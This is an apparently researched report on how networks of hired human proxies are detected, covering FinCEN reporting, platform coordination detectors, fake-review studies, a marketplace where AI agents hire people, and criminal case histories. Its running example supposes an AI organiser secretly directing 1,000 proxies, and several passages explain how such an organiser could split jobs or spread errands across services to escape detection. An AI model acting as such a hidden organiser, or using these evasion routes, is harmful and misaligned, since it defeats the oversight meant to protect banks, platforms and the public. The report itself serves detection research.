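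For *Chinese Money Laundering Networks* (August 2025), FinCEN ran a wider search. It searched five years of reports for people with Chinese passports and for keywords associated with such networks, then removed false positives with software and by hand. This left 137,153 reports from 1,038 firms, covering about $312 billion. Few of the filers described the activity in the same terms. Only 18 reports used the word "daigou", which refers to people who buy goods for customers in China, but FinCEN connected many more to the practice through related terms.

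FinCEN found 43 reports on 83 adult day-care centres in New York, covering $766 million in suspicious activity. It then found further reports on companies that had received money from such centres and were owned by Chinese students. Combining the reports does appear to have revealed an alarming pattern that a bank that knew only one of the centres or students might have missed.

The method still started from a known type of crime and a nationality. FinCEN concluded that the networks rely on Chinese passport holders partly because it had selected the reports by passport. If a network hired proxies with varied backgrounds for ordinary-looking errands, there would be no particular passport or keyword to search for.

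In the most relevant case in FinCEN's analysis, a single firm, working by itself, identified thousands of people who bought electronics and gift cards in bulk for a group of companies, with more than seven million card charges worth over $6 billion between 2019 and 2024. A firm can therefore find such a network if its own records cover enough of it. FinCEN doesn't say when the firm found this one, so it's unclear whether detection took months or years.

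Both studies therefore mostly describe kinds of networks that somebody had already recognised. FinCEN's requests to firms reinforce this. After its 2025 advisory on Chinese laundering networks, FinCEN received more than 500 SARs containing the advisory's key term. Advisories probably help firms recognise a pattern, but someone has to identify it before FinCEN can write the advisory.

FinCEN could search its database without a typology. If each of the twenty banks in the running example reported one proxy and named the payer, a program that listed every company named by twenty different banks would find the network. The list would also include large employers, payment apps and gig platforms. The method would fail if the reports described only "transfers from an unknown business". FinCEN may already do something like this. In fiscal 2025 it gave law enforcement and other users about 540 unpublished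 analytical reports, up from nearly 400 the year before.

### Why a low recovery rate is not a detection rate

Critics of financial monitoring often cite Europol's estimate that authorities recover less than 2% of illicit funds. An earlier Europol study, *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016), estimated that EU authorities froze about 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and confiscated about 1.1%. These figures measure how much money authorities recover, so they don't show that monitoring misses 98% of it.

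Authorities can recover illicit money only if someone detects it, they investigate, the money is within reach and, usually, a court agrees. If banks report 40% of illicit money, and authorities investigate a tenth of what banks report and recover half of what they investigate, they recover 2% of the total. They would also recover 2% if banks reported only 4%, authorities investigated all of it and half was recoverable. Some recovered money doesn't come from bank monitoring, since police also seize cash and houses after ordinary investigations. Europol's recovery rate also depends on the total amount of illicit money, which is itself a rough estimate.

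Much of the money stolen in a fraud can be lost even after the fraud is detected. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program tries to quickly recover money stolen in online fraud, where the victim can usually identify the exact payment. Victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen funds in fiscal 2025. FinCEN's partners froze half of it and had returned $95.5 million, or 26%, to victims.

Recovery is even less informative for a proxy network, because the organiser in the example spends most of the money within the month on phones and server rental. Investigators who exposed all 1,000 proxies could stop the network even if they found almost nothing to confiscate.

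The evidence on what happens to reports is more useful here, although it is old. Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) found that authorities investigated only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports in the EU. In the United States, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). These reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that recorded responses from law enforcement, the median bank received one for about 4% of its SARs. If the two rates applied to the same bank, about one alert in 600 would lead to a known follow-up.

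The banks have an interest in showing that reporting is wasteful. The 4% also understates how often SARs are used, because an investigator can read one without contacting the bank. But the ratio of alerts to SARs fits the false-positive rate of up to 95% that the BIS Innovation Hub cites.

The 95% figure measures how often analysts agree with the software, so it could be too high or too low as a measure of error. Banks normally call an alert false when an analyst closes it, so a correct alert about a proxy counts as a false positive if the analyst finds nothing wrong. An alert that leads to a SAR counts as a success even if the customer is innocent. The figure does correctly describe the workload, which limits how much attention an analyst can give to each customer.

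### Fewer reports, aimed at higher risks

US regulators changed or proposed to change several rules in 2025 and 2026, mostly to reduce work they consider unproductive. In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking agencies published answers to common questions about suspicious activity reports (SARs). They explained that a transaction close to the $10,000 cash threshold does not by itself require a SAR, and that banks need not document a decision not to file or run a separate review of a customer after each SAR to check whether the activity has continued. The agencies wanted banks to focus on the reports most useful to law enforcement.

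The guidance could affect many reports, since roughly a quarter of the SARs filed in fiscal 2025, about 1.25 million, mentioned structuring. Fewer weak reports would make the rest easier to search. But in the running example, the reports on proxies are also weak, because they describe individuals with puzzling side incomes, and a bank that files less would probably drop these first. If analysts also stop recording why they closed an alert, a colleague who later sees a similar customer has less to compare with.

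In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a larger change, a rewrite of the requirements for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. According to the National Law Review, banks would have to direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones, and regulators would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking significant action against a bank. The Federal Reserve made a matching proposal in July. It would concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The FinCEN rule was still a proposal in late October 2026 and would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issued a final version.

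The Treasury argues that banks spend too much on formalities and should focus on national security priorities and serious risks. Banks have long made similar complaints. Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, reports disagreement about whether this shift would make supervision smarter or weaker.

The proposals' effect on detecting proxy networks depends on how banks use the time they save. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that banks would face no additional enforcement risk solely because they make effective use of AI and other advanced monitoring tools. This might persuade a cautious bank to try network-level detection. But the proposals would also move attention away from low-risk customers, and each proxy is a low-risk customer. Only the group is high-risk, and a bank can't classify it that way before finding it.

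Treasury is also considering higher thresholds for both SARs and CTRs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the department wanted to combine this with credit for how long a bank has known its customers (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*). He said the aim was to relieve small and community banks. Depending on the details, such a rule might leave the newly opened accounts in the example as visible as before but give organisers a reason to recruit people who have had the same account for ten years.

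### Less information about who is paying

Telling a proxy network from a payroll usually depends on knowing who the payer is, and recent rule changes mostly help the organiser. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small US companies to tell FinCEN who ultimately owned them, but FinCEN exempted domestic companies in March 2025. Bloomberg Law's *New Treasury Beneficial Ownership Rule Defangs Transparency Law* (2025) put the number that still had to report at just under 12,000 a year, compared with an original estimate of about 32 million. A final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026, and FinCEN announced that it would delete what US owners had already reported.

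Treasury presented the decision as relief for millions of small businesses and called it "a victory for common sense" in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*. Critics argue that criminals regularly use US shell companies. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency, points out that FinCEN's director had told Congress that domestic companies sometimes pose a financial crime risk. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026 to overturn the rule and challenged the planned deletion, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

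The database would not have exposed a proxy network by itself, because companies reported their own owners and an organiser who lied to a bank could also lie to FinCEN. But the lie would have been an offence, and investigators could have checked whether 50 paying companies had the same owner. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* that banks had also hoped to use the data to check their customers.

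Banks still have to identify the owners of companies that open accounts with them. Since February 2026 they no longer have to repeat this each time an existing company customer opens another account, and FinCEN proposed in November to make that change permanent. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) explains that a bank would still have to check again if it learned something that cast doubt on the earlier information. The payer's bank would therefore usually have an owner's name on file, but the twenty banks that receive the payments would have to ask for it.

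FinCEN also dropped a plan that would have covered the payments in the example. US firms have to collect identifying information on transfers of $3,000 or more and pass it along with the payment. In 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering that threshold to $250 for transfers that begin or end outside the country, and clarifying that the requirement covers cryptocurrency. FinCEN withdrew the proposal in November 2026 (Keely, 2026, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*). A foreign organiser's monthly payment of $400 falls between the two thresholds, so this rule doesn't require banks to record who sent it, though many do.

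Some changes let monitors see more. Until March 2027, money services businesses along parts of the southwest border must report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. FinCEN renewed that order in September 2026 but narrowed it in Texas and New Mexico from whole counties to particular ZIP codes. Targeted orders like this produce very detailed data where officials already expect a problem.

Regulators also reminded banks in September 2026 that confidentiality rules do not stop them from talking to customers about suspicious activity, as long as they don't reveal a SAR. A bank can ask what a payment is for or where the money came from. In nearly 7% of the smuggling reports from money services businesses, the customer admitted that the money was meant to help smuggle a friend or relative into the country. A proxy who doesn't know anything is wrong has even less reason to lie, and may tell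 the bank that a company they have never met pays them to buy phones. But the question could also alert the organiser if the proxy mentions it to whoever sends the instructions.

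## Platform studies of accounts that act together

Banks mostly start from one suspicious customer, but large online platforms have searched for whole groups of accounts for more than a decade. Spam, fake followers and political propaganda often come from thousands of accounts that look unremarkable individually. Some platforms have published data on the accounts they removed, so researchers can test detectors on real operations instead of simulated ones.

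These detectors look for coordination, meaning accounts whose actions match more often than those of independent people would. *Beyond Disinformation*, a review of research on online deception, explains that they rely on the assumption that legitimate users normally show some individuality, so a group that lacks it is suspicious. This assumption fits fake accounts well but proxies less well, because a proxy is a real person who does plenty of other things.

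### SynchroTrap at Facebook

The best-documented large deployment is an old one. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe SynchroTrap, which Facebook ran on its own site and on Instagram. It worked like this:

1. Record each action as an account, a time and an object. The object is either the thing being promoted (a page, an app or an Instagram account) or the internet address that the action came from.
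2. Count two accounts' actions as a match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour.
3. Calculate each pair's similarity over a week, which is the number of matched actions divided by the total number of actions, counting each match once.
4. Link the pairs whose similarity is above a threshold, and treat all accounts connected by such links as one group.
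5. Discard groups of fewer than 200 accounts. Facebook's security team had found that almost every account in the larger groups was malicious.

The choice of objects reflects attackers' constraints. They have a limited number of machines, and their customers want a certain number of likes or followers by a deadline, so many accounts act from the same addresses or on the same target at about the same time. Comparing only accounts that share an object also makes the computation manageable. Even with Facebook's more than 600 million daily users, a cluster of 200 machines could combine a week's comparisons in about 15 hours.

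In August 2013, SynchroTrap flagged more than two million accounts in 1,156 groups.

| Activity | Groups | Accounts flagged | Missed by Facebook's other systems | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking pages | 201 | 730,000 | 76% | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 89% | 99.7% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 98% | 100% |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | no comparison | 100% |
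| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | no comparison | 100% |

Security staff estimated precision by checking random samples by hand. They could not measure recall because nobody knew how many malicious accounts Facebook had. The fourth column is strong evidence that looking at groups reveals accounts that other checks miss. About 80% of the groups had fewer than 1,000 accounts, so a network of 1,000 proxies would have been among the larger ones.

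Most of the accounts SynchroTrap caught were probably fake or hijacked. Among the app-install accounts that Facebook's staff reviewed, attackers had taken over 43% with malware and 21% by tricking their owners, and 29% were fake. For logins and photo uploads, SynchroTrap relied on shared internet addresses, which wouldn't expose hired people who use their own phones. For the other three activities it relied on a shared target, which hired people can't avoid if their job is to follow a particular account by a deadline.

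Hired people also follow accounts that nobody paid them to follow, which lowers their similarity score. Two fake accounts that follow only the same 20 people, at the same times, have a similarity of 1. If two hired people follow those 20 at the same times but each also follows a different 80, their similarity is 20 ÷ 180, or 0.11. Facebook keeps its real thresholds secret, but the ones in its published speed tests ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. A detector could still catch the hired pair if it measured how unlikely the 20 matches are to occur by chance, instead of their share of the pair's activity.

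### Telling coordination from coincidence

Recent methods use a null model, a description of how accounts would behave if they acted independently. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) keep each account's level of activity and each item's popularity but shuffle who shared what. They then check how often the shuffled data contain a pair of accounts as similar as a given pair in the real data.

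The same similarity between two accounts can be strong or weak evidence of coordination, depending on how active they are. In data from a Cuban information operation, two pairs of accounts had nearly the same similarity in the hashtags they used, about 0.74. Chance would produce such a close match less than 1% of the time for the less active pair but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair, because people who post constantly end up using most of the popular hashtags.

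Silva and colleagues combined this kind of evidence for reposts, hashtags and links, and used it to rank accounts in nine operations. On average, the best version ranked a randomly chosen operation account above a randomly chosen ordinary one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was almost 100% for a Venezuelan operation and 97% for the Cuban one, but only 34%, worse than guessing, for one of the Iranian operations.

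Shuffling in this way ignores when people acted. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) gives a shared action more weight the closer together in time two accounts took it, rather than using a fixed cut-off such as SynchroTrap's hour. It also analyses each type of action separately, so that accounts can't hide coordinated hashtags among thousands of random likes.

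It is hard to know in advance which type of action will reveal accounts that act together. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) compared accounts on five types: whom they reposted, their wording, their hashtags, the links they shared and their images. After the researchers removed weak connections, only reposts and wording still connected any accounts, so an analysis of hashtags and shared links alone would have found no connected accounts.

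*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026), the most thorough test so far, examined 26 operations and seven types of action with four null models. The simplest models assume only that, without coordination, an account's actions would be spread evenly over some period. The stricter ones allow for people's daily routines, or for the rush of attention when a post becomes popular. The paper also used the theory of hidden dense groups to predict when a fast method should be able to detect an operation. It predicted that such a method should succeed in 84% of cases under the simplest null model, but in only 36% under the one that allows for popular posts.

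So whether an operation is detectable depends heavily on what the analyst accepts as coincidence. Part of the drop is an artefact, because the data include only a sample of ordinary accounts, so many posts appear to have just two sharers.

The team's best method had a median F1 score of 0.62 on reposts, the easiest type of action, and 0.40 across all seven types. The best of 20 earlier methods scored 0.39. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers gave their method the number of operation accounts to look for. The median was at most 0.04 where the theory predicted that detection would be hard or impossible, so the theory seems to identify the cases where detection fails.

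In nearly every case, the search also returned a group more tightly linked than chance would explain, whether or not that group was the operation. When the team pooled all types of action, most accounts in the group were ordinary, and operation accounts typically made up only 4% to 22% of it, depending on the null model.

The simplest null models recovered the operations best, even though they described ordinary accounts worst. Iannucci and colleagues take this as a sign that the accounts in the data weren't hiding their timing. Platforms can only label operations they have caught, so better-hidden ones may be missing from the benchmark. The result could also come from how researchers sampled the ordinary accounts. If the accounts weren't hiding their timing, even these modest scores overstate how well detection would work against a careful organiser.

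### Paid reviewers

Researchers who study real people working for hidden customers mostly call the practice crowdturfing. The customers pay many workers to post, follow or review as if they were acting on their own. This is the closest match to a proxy network that anyone has measured on a large scale. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* reviews earlier research that found about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved some kind of abuse, such as creating accounts or manipulating social media.

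The best evidence on detection comes from Amazon. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) tracked private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers. It found about 23 such groups on a typical day, with an average of 16,000 members and 568 daily review requests per group. Each recruit is a real person with a real account who actually buys the product and writes a five-star review. The seller then refunds the price, sometimes adding a commission.

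Research assistants collected a random sample of about 1,500 products from these groups. The team added 2,714 competing products for comparison, then linked any two products that had reviewers in common. Most products draw their reviews from millions of customers, but sellers who buy reviews depend on a much smaller pool of willing people, so their products share reviewers and form tight clusters.

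The team trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest, using different kinds of information.

| Information used | Review buyers found | Other products wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 80% | 16% | 82% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 75% | 14% | 81% |
| Review text | 56% | 7% | 77% |
| Images | 34% | 21% | 60% |
| Everything | 83% | 12% | 86% |

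Shared reviewers were the most informative single signal, though only slightly better than ratings and timing. He et al. argue that shared reviewers are also harder to disguise, because a seller can more easily ask for different wording than find a new pool of reviewers.

More than a third of the products in the study had bought reviews, so about four in five of the products that the full classifier flagged had in fact bought them. If only 2% of products bought reviews, the same error rates would mean that only one in eight flagged products had done so.

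The team then applied the method beyond the sample, to Amazon's whole Home & Kitchen category, with 65,000 products and 11 million reviews. They sorted the products into 20 clusters without using any labels, then ran the trained classifier on them. Two clusters, with 3.4% of the products, contained about 70% of those the classifier identified as review buyers. UCLA Anderson Review puts the number of suspicious products at about 1,500.

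This is encouraging but partly circular. Nobody knew which of the 65,000 products had really bought reviews, and the classifier relied on some of the same network measures as the clustering. The false-alarm rate must also have been lower than the 12% in the original test. At that rate, the classifier would have wrongly flagged more than 7,000 products, but even if it flagged every product in those two clusters, it flagged at most about 3,200 in the whole category, or 5%. The original comparison products were close competitors of the review buyers, so they were probably harder to tell apart from them than a typical product is. How many real buyers the classifier missed in the wider category is unknown.

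A later study by some of the same researchers, *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026), used only public data to identify 92.2% of the reviewers whom the team had separately observed being recruited. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that had appeared in the recruitment groups. The other 13 aren't necessarily errors, since sellers may have recruited reviewers elsewhere.

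Overgoor and colleagues also estimate that about one in eight five-star reviews from verified purchases in a 2023 collection of Amazon reviews belongs to a structure that looks like coordinated recruitment. This estimate is less certain because it depends on how many genuine reviewers the method wrongly includes. But the study shows that outsiders can detect large numbers of hired people, even when each review comes from a real purchase.

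Both studies work because the same people do the job repeatedly. Suppose the organiser of the 1,000 proxies hides behind 50 companies and pays each proxy from a randomly chosen one each month. After three months, any two companies would have two or three payees in common. Two unrelated companies with as many payees, in a population of a million, would almost never share one. Anyone who could see all the payments could link the companies the way He and colleagues linked products. If each company always paid the same 20 proxies, the companies would share no payees and could not be linked this way.

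Companies can also act against recruitment. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) reports that Amazon sued more than 10,000 people who moderated Facebook groups that brokered reviews. Sellers were vulnerable in these groups because they had to advertise to strangers to find reviewers.

### A marketplace where AI agents hire people

An AI organiser would also have to recruit somewhere, and the RentAHuman marketplace lets software post jobs directly. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* examined the 303 postings that were publicly visible on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the first of them appeared. The postings offered 12,049 places in total, since one posting can hire many people, at a median price of $25 per worker. Workers had filled fewer than 3% of the places, so the total mainly shows how much work requesters wanted done.

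Of the 303 postings, 99 came through programmatic channels, which let a program submit postings without using the website. This doesn't prove that an autonomous AI wrote them, because a person can use the same channels with a simple script or approve each posting that an AI agent drafts. The count can also miss AI postings, because software that operates a web browser looks like a human visitor.

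The two researchers sorted the postings they considered abusive into six classes.

| Class | Postings | Median price | Most places in one posting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | 100 | Create email accounts in bulk |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | 1 | Attend job interviews as someone else |
| Reconnaissance | 12 | $10 | 10 | Phone a library to confirm its opening hours |
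| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | 500 | Follow a page |
| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | 1 | Assist with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | 50 | Pass an identity check at a crypto exchange |

Some of these jobs would be useful to the organiser in the running example. One posting offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform and drew 35 applications. Other jobs look harmless, such as a call to a library, which probably is harmless unless it serves a larger plan.

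The study also found three signs of automation. The first was bursts of postings. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, and the median gap across the programmatic channels was under four minutes, compared with 34 minutes for the website. The second was reused templates. The researchers found 55 clusters of nearly identical titles, some of which linked postings from the same account under changing display names. The third was shared reporting channels. Several postings told workers to send their results to the same outside address. Some gave an address that a computer uses to refer to itself, which is no use to a worker, but a program could easily list it by mistake.

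These signs reveal the organiser's side of the network. A bank looking at 1,000 proxies has to work out what connects them, but the marketplace may have all 1,000 listed under one posting. If the organiser splits the job into 100 postings to look smaller, the template and the reporting address may still link those postings.

The researchers then wrote seven rules to screen for requests to create accounts, shared passwords, contact or payment outside the site, help with login codes, demands for secrecy or impersonation, many places at a low price, and paid following. Together the rules flagged 52 postings, and the researchers counted only one of these as a false alarm. The rule about many places at a low price flagged 35 of the 52.

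That success rate would probably be lower on new postings. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the postings and tested them on the same ones, and they didn't count test and spam postings as false alarms. The 51 correct flags also don't match the 35 postings in the six classes. The researchers acknowledge that a requester could get around the rules by rewording a job or splitting it up. Still, the early abuse was crude enough for simple filters to catch, and the site apparently wasn't using any.

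Later measurements are scarce. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings on 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman, and recorded what proof of work each one demanded. The two samples aren't comparable enough to give a growth rate, and the later study didn't set out to measure abuse. But proof requirements matter for detection because an organiser who can't watch the work has to ask for evidence, such as photographs or receipts, and each request creates another record that could link the proxies.

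The supply of workers has grown. RentAHuman's early figures showed more than 160,000 people available and only 81 AI agents posting jobs, according to Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*. The site's *Hire humans for any task* page now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. If most of these are real people willing to work, an organiser there would have much less need than Amazon sellers did to reuse the same people.

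### One action on each of many services

Nearly all of these methods depend on repetition within a single service. Silva and colleagues tested only accounts with at least ten posts of the relevant type. This filter and two related ones removed about half of the nearly 10,000 operation accounts, and 91% of those in one Iranian operation. The filters are sensible because one or two shared links reveal very little about a pair of accounts, but they exclude anyone who acts only once.

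SynchroTrap's minimum of 200 accounts has a similar effect. An organiser who divided 1,000 proxies evenly among six services would have about 167 on each, too few for any service to report under that rule. A proxy who buys one phone from one shop, rents one server and opens one account leaves a single ordinary event in each company's records.

Combining evidence from several types of action should help in theory. Iannucci and colleagues calculate that if a group coordinates in several independent, equally strong ways, the signal needed in each falls with the square root of the number of ways. With seven types of action, each signal could be about 2.6 times weaker. In the 26 real operations, most of this benefit disappeared. Pairs of accounts that shared any activity did so in an average of only 1.34 of the seven types, and different parts of an operation did different things. Combining the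 evidence made an operation easy to detect only when at least one type of action had already done so by itself.

All of that evidence came from one platform. To combine their data, companies would have to work out which customers they have in common, and they have less reason to share data than banks do. So platforms are well placed to catch an organiser who needs many people to do the same thing in the same place, such as leaving reviews or following an account, but they would struggle to catch one who needs a variety of errands done, except at the marketplace that recruits the workers.

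### Fans, campaigners and co-workers

Many genuine groups also act together. Fans repost a singer's announcement within minutes, campaigners copy a suggested message to their representatives, and employees share their company's news the morning it comes out. A null model can account for popular posts and busy accounts, but even a perfect test of independence would flag these groups, because their members really are coordinating. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't account for shared interests or communities.

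Good comparison groups prevent some of these mistakes. Earlier studies had reported coordination between different states' information operations, but Iannucci and colleagues note that the statistical evidence for it disappeared once other researchers included ordinary accounts as controls.

Judging whole groups also makes the remaining false alarms easier to handle. Suppose a platform has 10,000 tightly linked genuine groups and 10 proxy networks, and a detector finds 8 of the networks but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine groups. Investigators would have 108 groups to check, about one in 14 of them a proxy network, compared with the million false alarms in the earlier account-level example. But each mistake affects many people. If the wrongly flagged groups average 500 members, acting on every flag would penalise 50,000 innocent users.

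An investigator still has to find out whether someone is secretly paying or directing the group. Amazon has an easier problem than most because a secretly refunded five-star review breaks its rules no matter who organises it, whereas a proxy who buys a phone may not have broken any rule.

To limit the harm from mistakes, Facebook asked flagged users to pass a CAPTCHA or answer a text message, and cancelled only the actions that matched the rest of the group. A hired person would pass these challenges as easily as a real fan. Depending on the activity, SynchroTrap caught between 5% and 15% of the accounts a second time, in part because someone had passed the challenge.

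## Case reports: how large human-run networks came to light

Police and prosecutors have broken up many proxy networks, and the published accounts sometimes show how they were detected. Four kinds of case, all organised by humans, are documented well enough to compare: a mass cash withdrawal in Japan, North Korean remote workers with helpers in the United States, group buying of cold medicine, and money mules in Europe.

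### Three hours in Japan

Early on Sunday 15 May 2016, more than 100 people began withdrawing cash from convenience-store ATMs in Tokyo and 16 other prefectures. In under three hours they made over 14,000 withdrawals of 100,000 yen each, about 1.44 billion yen in total, according to Help Net Security's *Criminals stole $12.7 million from ATMs in Japan*. The reported loss later rose to 1.8 billion yen. The group used forged cards with data from Standard Bank in South Africa.

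TechCentral's *Inside the R300m Standard Bank heist* (2016) reports that the thieves used 1,600 cards at 1,400 cash machines. If exactly 100 people took part, each made 140 withdrawals on average, or one every 77 seconds, including travel between shops. That seems barely possible, so there were probably many more than 100.

Each machine paid out only about ten times on average, so the activity at any one of them did not stand out much. But a bank that issues a card normally has to approve each withdrawal, so Standard Bank could have seen the whole pattern, which was nearly 80 requests a minute from Japan, all for the same amount. That pattern is obvious without a statistical test, but there was little time to act on it. At 8 million yen a minute, a bank that took an hour to notice and block the cards would have lost a third of the total.

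The organisers seem to have understood this. A security consultant quoted by Lincoln Daily News thought they had chosen a badly protected network in a low-risk country because they guessed that fraud software would not automatically block the withdrawals.

Cash-machine records pointed to cards from a single South African bank, News Express reported, and police also had security-camera images. Investigators therefore knew at once that a network existed, but identifying its members took longer, and the thieves were still at large when the first reports appeared.

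The banks responded by lowering their withdrawal limits. Seven Bank, which runs the machines in 7-Eleven shops, halved its maximum withdrawal on foreign cards to 50,000 yen, and another operator cut its limit from 200,000 yen to 40,000 (Macau Daily Times' *Japanese banks tighten up after USD16 million taken from ATMs* (2016)). At Seven Bank's new limit, the same theft would take 28,000 withdrawals, requiring twice as many people or twice as much time.

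### Laptop farms

The North Korean scheme works much more slowly. Programmers working for the North Korean government apply for remote jobs at US companies under stolen, borrowed or invented American identities. A helper in the United States receives the employer's laptop, keeps it running at home, and lets the programmer control it from abroad, so the new employee appears to be in the country. Investigators call a house full of these machines a laptop farm. The helpers are the proxies for the hidden programmers and the government behind them.

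The best-known helper is Christina Chapman of Arizona, who took part from October 2020 to October 2023. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* reports that the scheme involved 68 stolen identities, 309 US companies and two international ones. Chapman charged $176,850 for her help, about 1% of the more than $17 million the scheme brought in, according to Fortune (2025). A judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

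Each company saw an employee who worked from home, while the signs of a network were in other organizations' records. Laptops from many employers were sent to one address and connected to the internet there, and each stolen identity was used at more than four employers on average. A delivery company, an internet provider or the tax authorities could in principle have noticed these patterns if they had been looking for them.

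Some of the people whose identities the workers used ended up with false tax debts, and one could not get unemployment benefit because a worker was using the same Social Security number (Fortune (2025)). It isn't clear whether a complaint from one of them started the investigation, or what else led the FBI to Chapman.

TechNadu's *US Resident Sentenced for Leading $17M North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* reports that agents searching Chapman's home in 2023 found 90 laptops, to which she had attached notes with the company and identity that went with each one. Identifying a network's members is usually the hard part, but here notes in one house identified many of them. She had also shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Woman Gets Eight Years for Part in $17m North Korean Scheme*, so the search could not have found all of the equipment.

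In June 2025, the Justice Department announced charges in Massachusetts over a scheme that allegedly ran from about 2021 to October 2024 and used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies. The scheme brought in more than $5 million. At least six US helpers received at least $696,000 of this, or up to 14%, a much larger share than Chapman received. Two of the helpers also set up shell companies with websites to make it look as if the workers were employed by real US businesses.

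In October 2024, investigators searched eight locations in that case and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. In June 2025, in other investigations, the FBI searched 21 known or suspected laptop farms in 14 states and seized about 137 laptops, an average of six or seven per address, compared with 90 at Chapman's. The organisers may have begun to spread the machines out, or the FBI may have found the largest farm early. The department did not explain what first led investigators to any of these addresses.

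Officials knew the general pattern by then. The US government had published a warning about North Korean remote workers in May 2022, the first of several that the Justice Department (2025) listed when it announced another indictment, of two North Koreans and three helpers. Chapman's farm operated for about 17 more months after that warning. In November 2025, prosecutors announced further cases involving helpers in the United States and Ukraine and more than 136 US companies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025).

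### Cold medicine under a purchase limit

The best data on proxies comes from pharmacies. Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, is the main ingredient of methamphetamine made in the United States. Since 2006, federal law has limited each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month, and required sellers to record every buyer's name and address. Drug producers responded by recruiting people, including students, pensioners and homeless people, to buy the legal maximum at several shops and hand it over. A box that costs $7 or less can sell for $30 to $100, according to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013).

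By December 2012, pharmacies in 17 states were entering their sales in a shared database, the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), which blocked any sale that would take the buyer over the limit. Its operator, Equifax, now reports in *NPLEx* that 38 states have used it. The database holds close to what a network-level detector would need, a shared record of who bought how much, when and where, across many shops and several states. But its automatic check works at the account level, comparing each buyer's purchases with that buyer's own limit. In 2011 the check blocked about 435,000 purchases, or 2.7% of those attempted.

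In 2012, a routine traffic stop in Tennessee led officers to a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identity documents over nine months to buy over 664 grams. The database had blocked only one of their purchases.

The false documents may have helped the ring more by disguising its purchases than by increasing its supply. Eight people buying the legal maximum in their own names for nine months could have obtained 648 grams, almost as much. But reaching the limit every month would look odd to anyone who checked, whereas 70 people each buying about nine grams over nine months would look like ordinary customers with colds.

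Officers in some states told GAO that they don't actively use the tracking systems to find cases. They rely on informants, telephone hotlines, public complaints and traffic stops, then use the purchase records to build a prosecution. Others had more success with the systems, but they started with people they already suspected. A Tennessee task force put a watch on someone linked to the drug trade, received an automatic email when that person next bought pseudoephedrine, and found that the medicine went to a producer in Mississippi. Investigators seem to use banks' suspicious activity reports in much the same way.

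Blocking transactions can even make networks harder to find. Indiana and Tennessee previously used systems that recorded purchases over the limit without preventing them. Anyone who went over had committed an offence, which gave police a suspect and grounds for a search warrant. When the new system refused those sales, officials in both states found that investigations took longer, because buyers no longer identified themselves by going over the limit. A bank that automatically declines odd payments could create the same problem, unless it also records the attempts and someone reads the records.

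### Money mules in Europe

European police forces run joint operations against mules, mostly in the autumn, and publish the totals.

| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests | Mules per recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 | 57 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 | 39 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 | 23 |

The 2023 figures come from the European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*, which also reports about 2,822 participating financial institutions, or fewer than four identified mules per institution. The totals cover many unrelated networks in more than 20 countries and depend on how much effort the police put in and for how long, so the fall after 2021 doesn't show that there were fewer mules. A 2025 count from EMPACT, the EU's programme of joint police work, identified 747 accounts linked to investment fraud.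 It can't continue the series because it counts accounts rather than mules.

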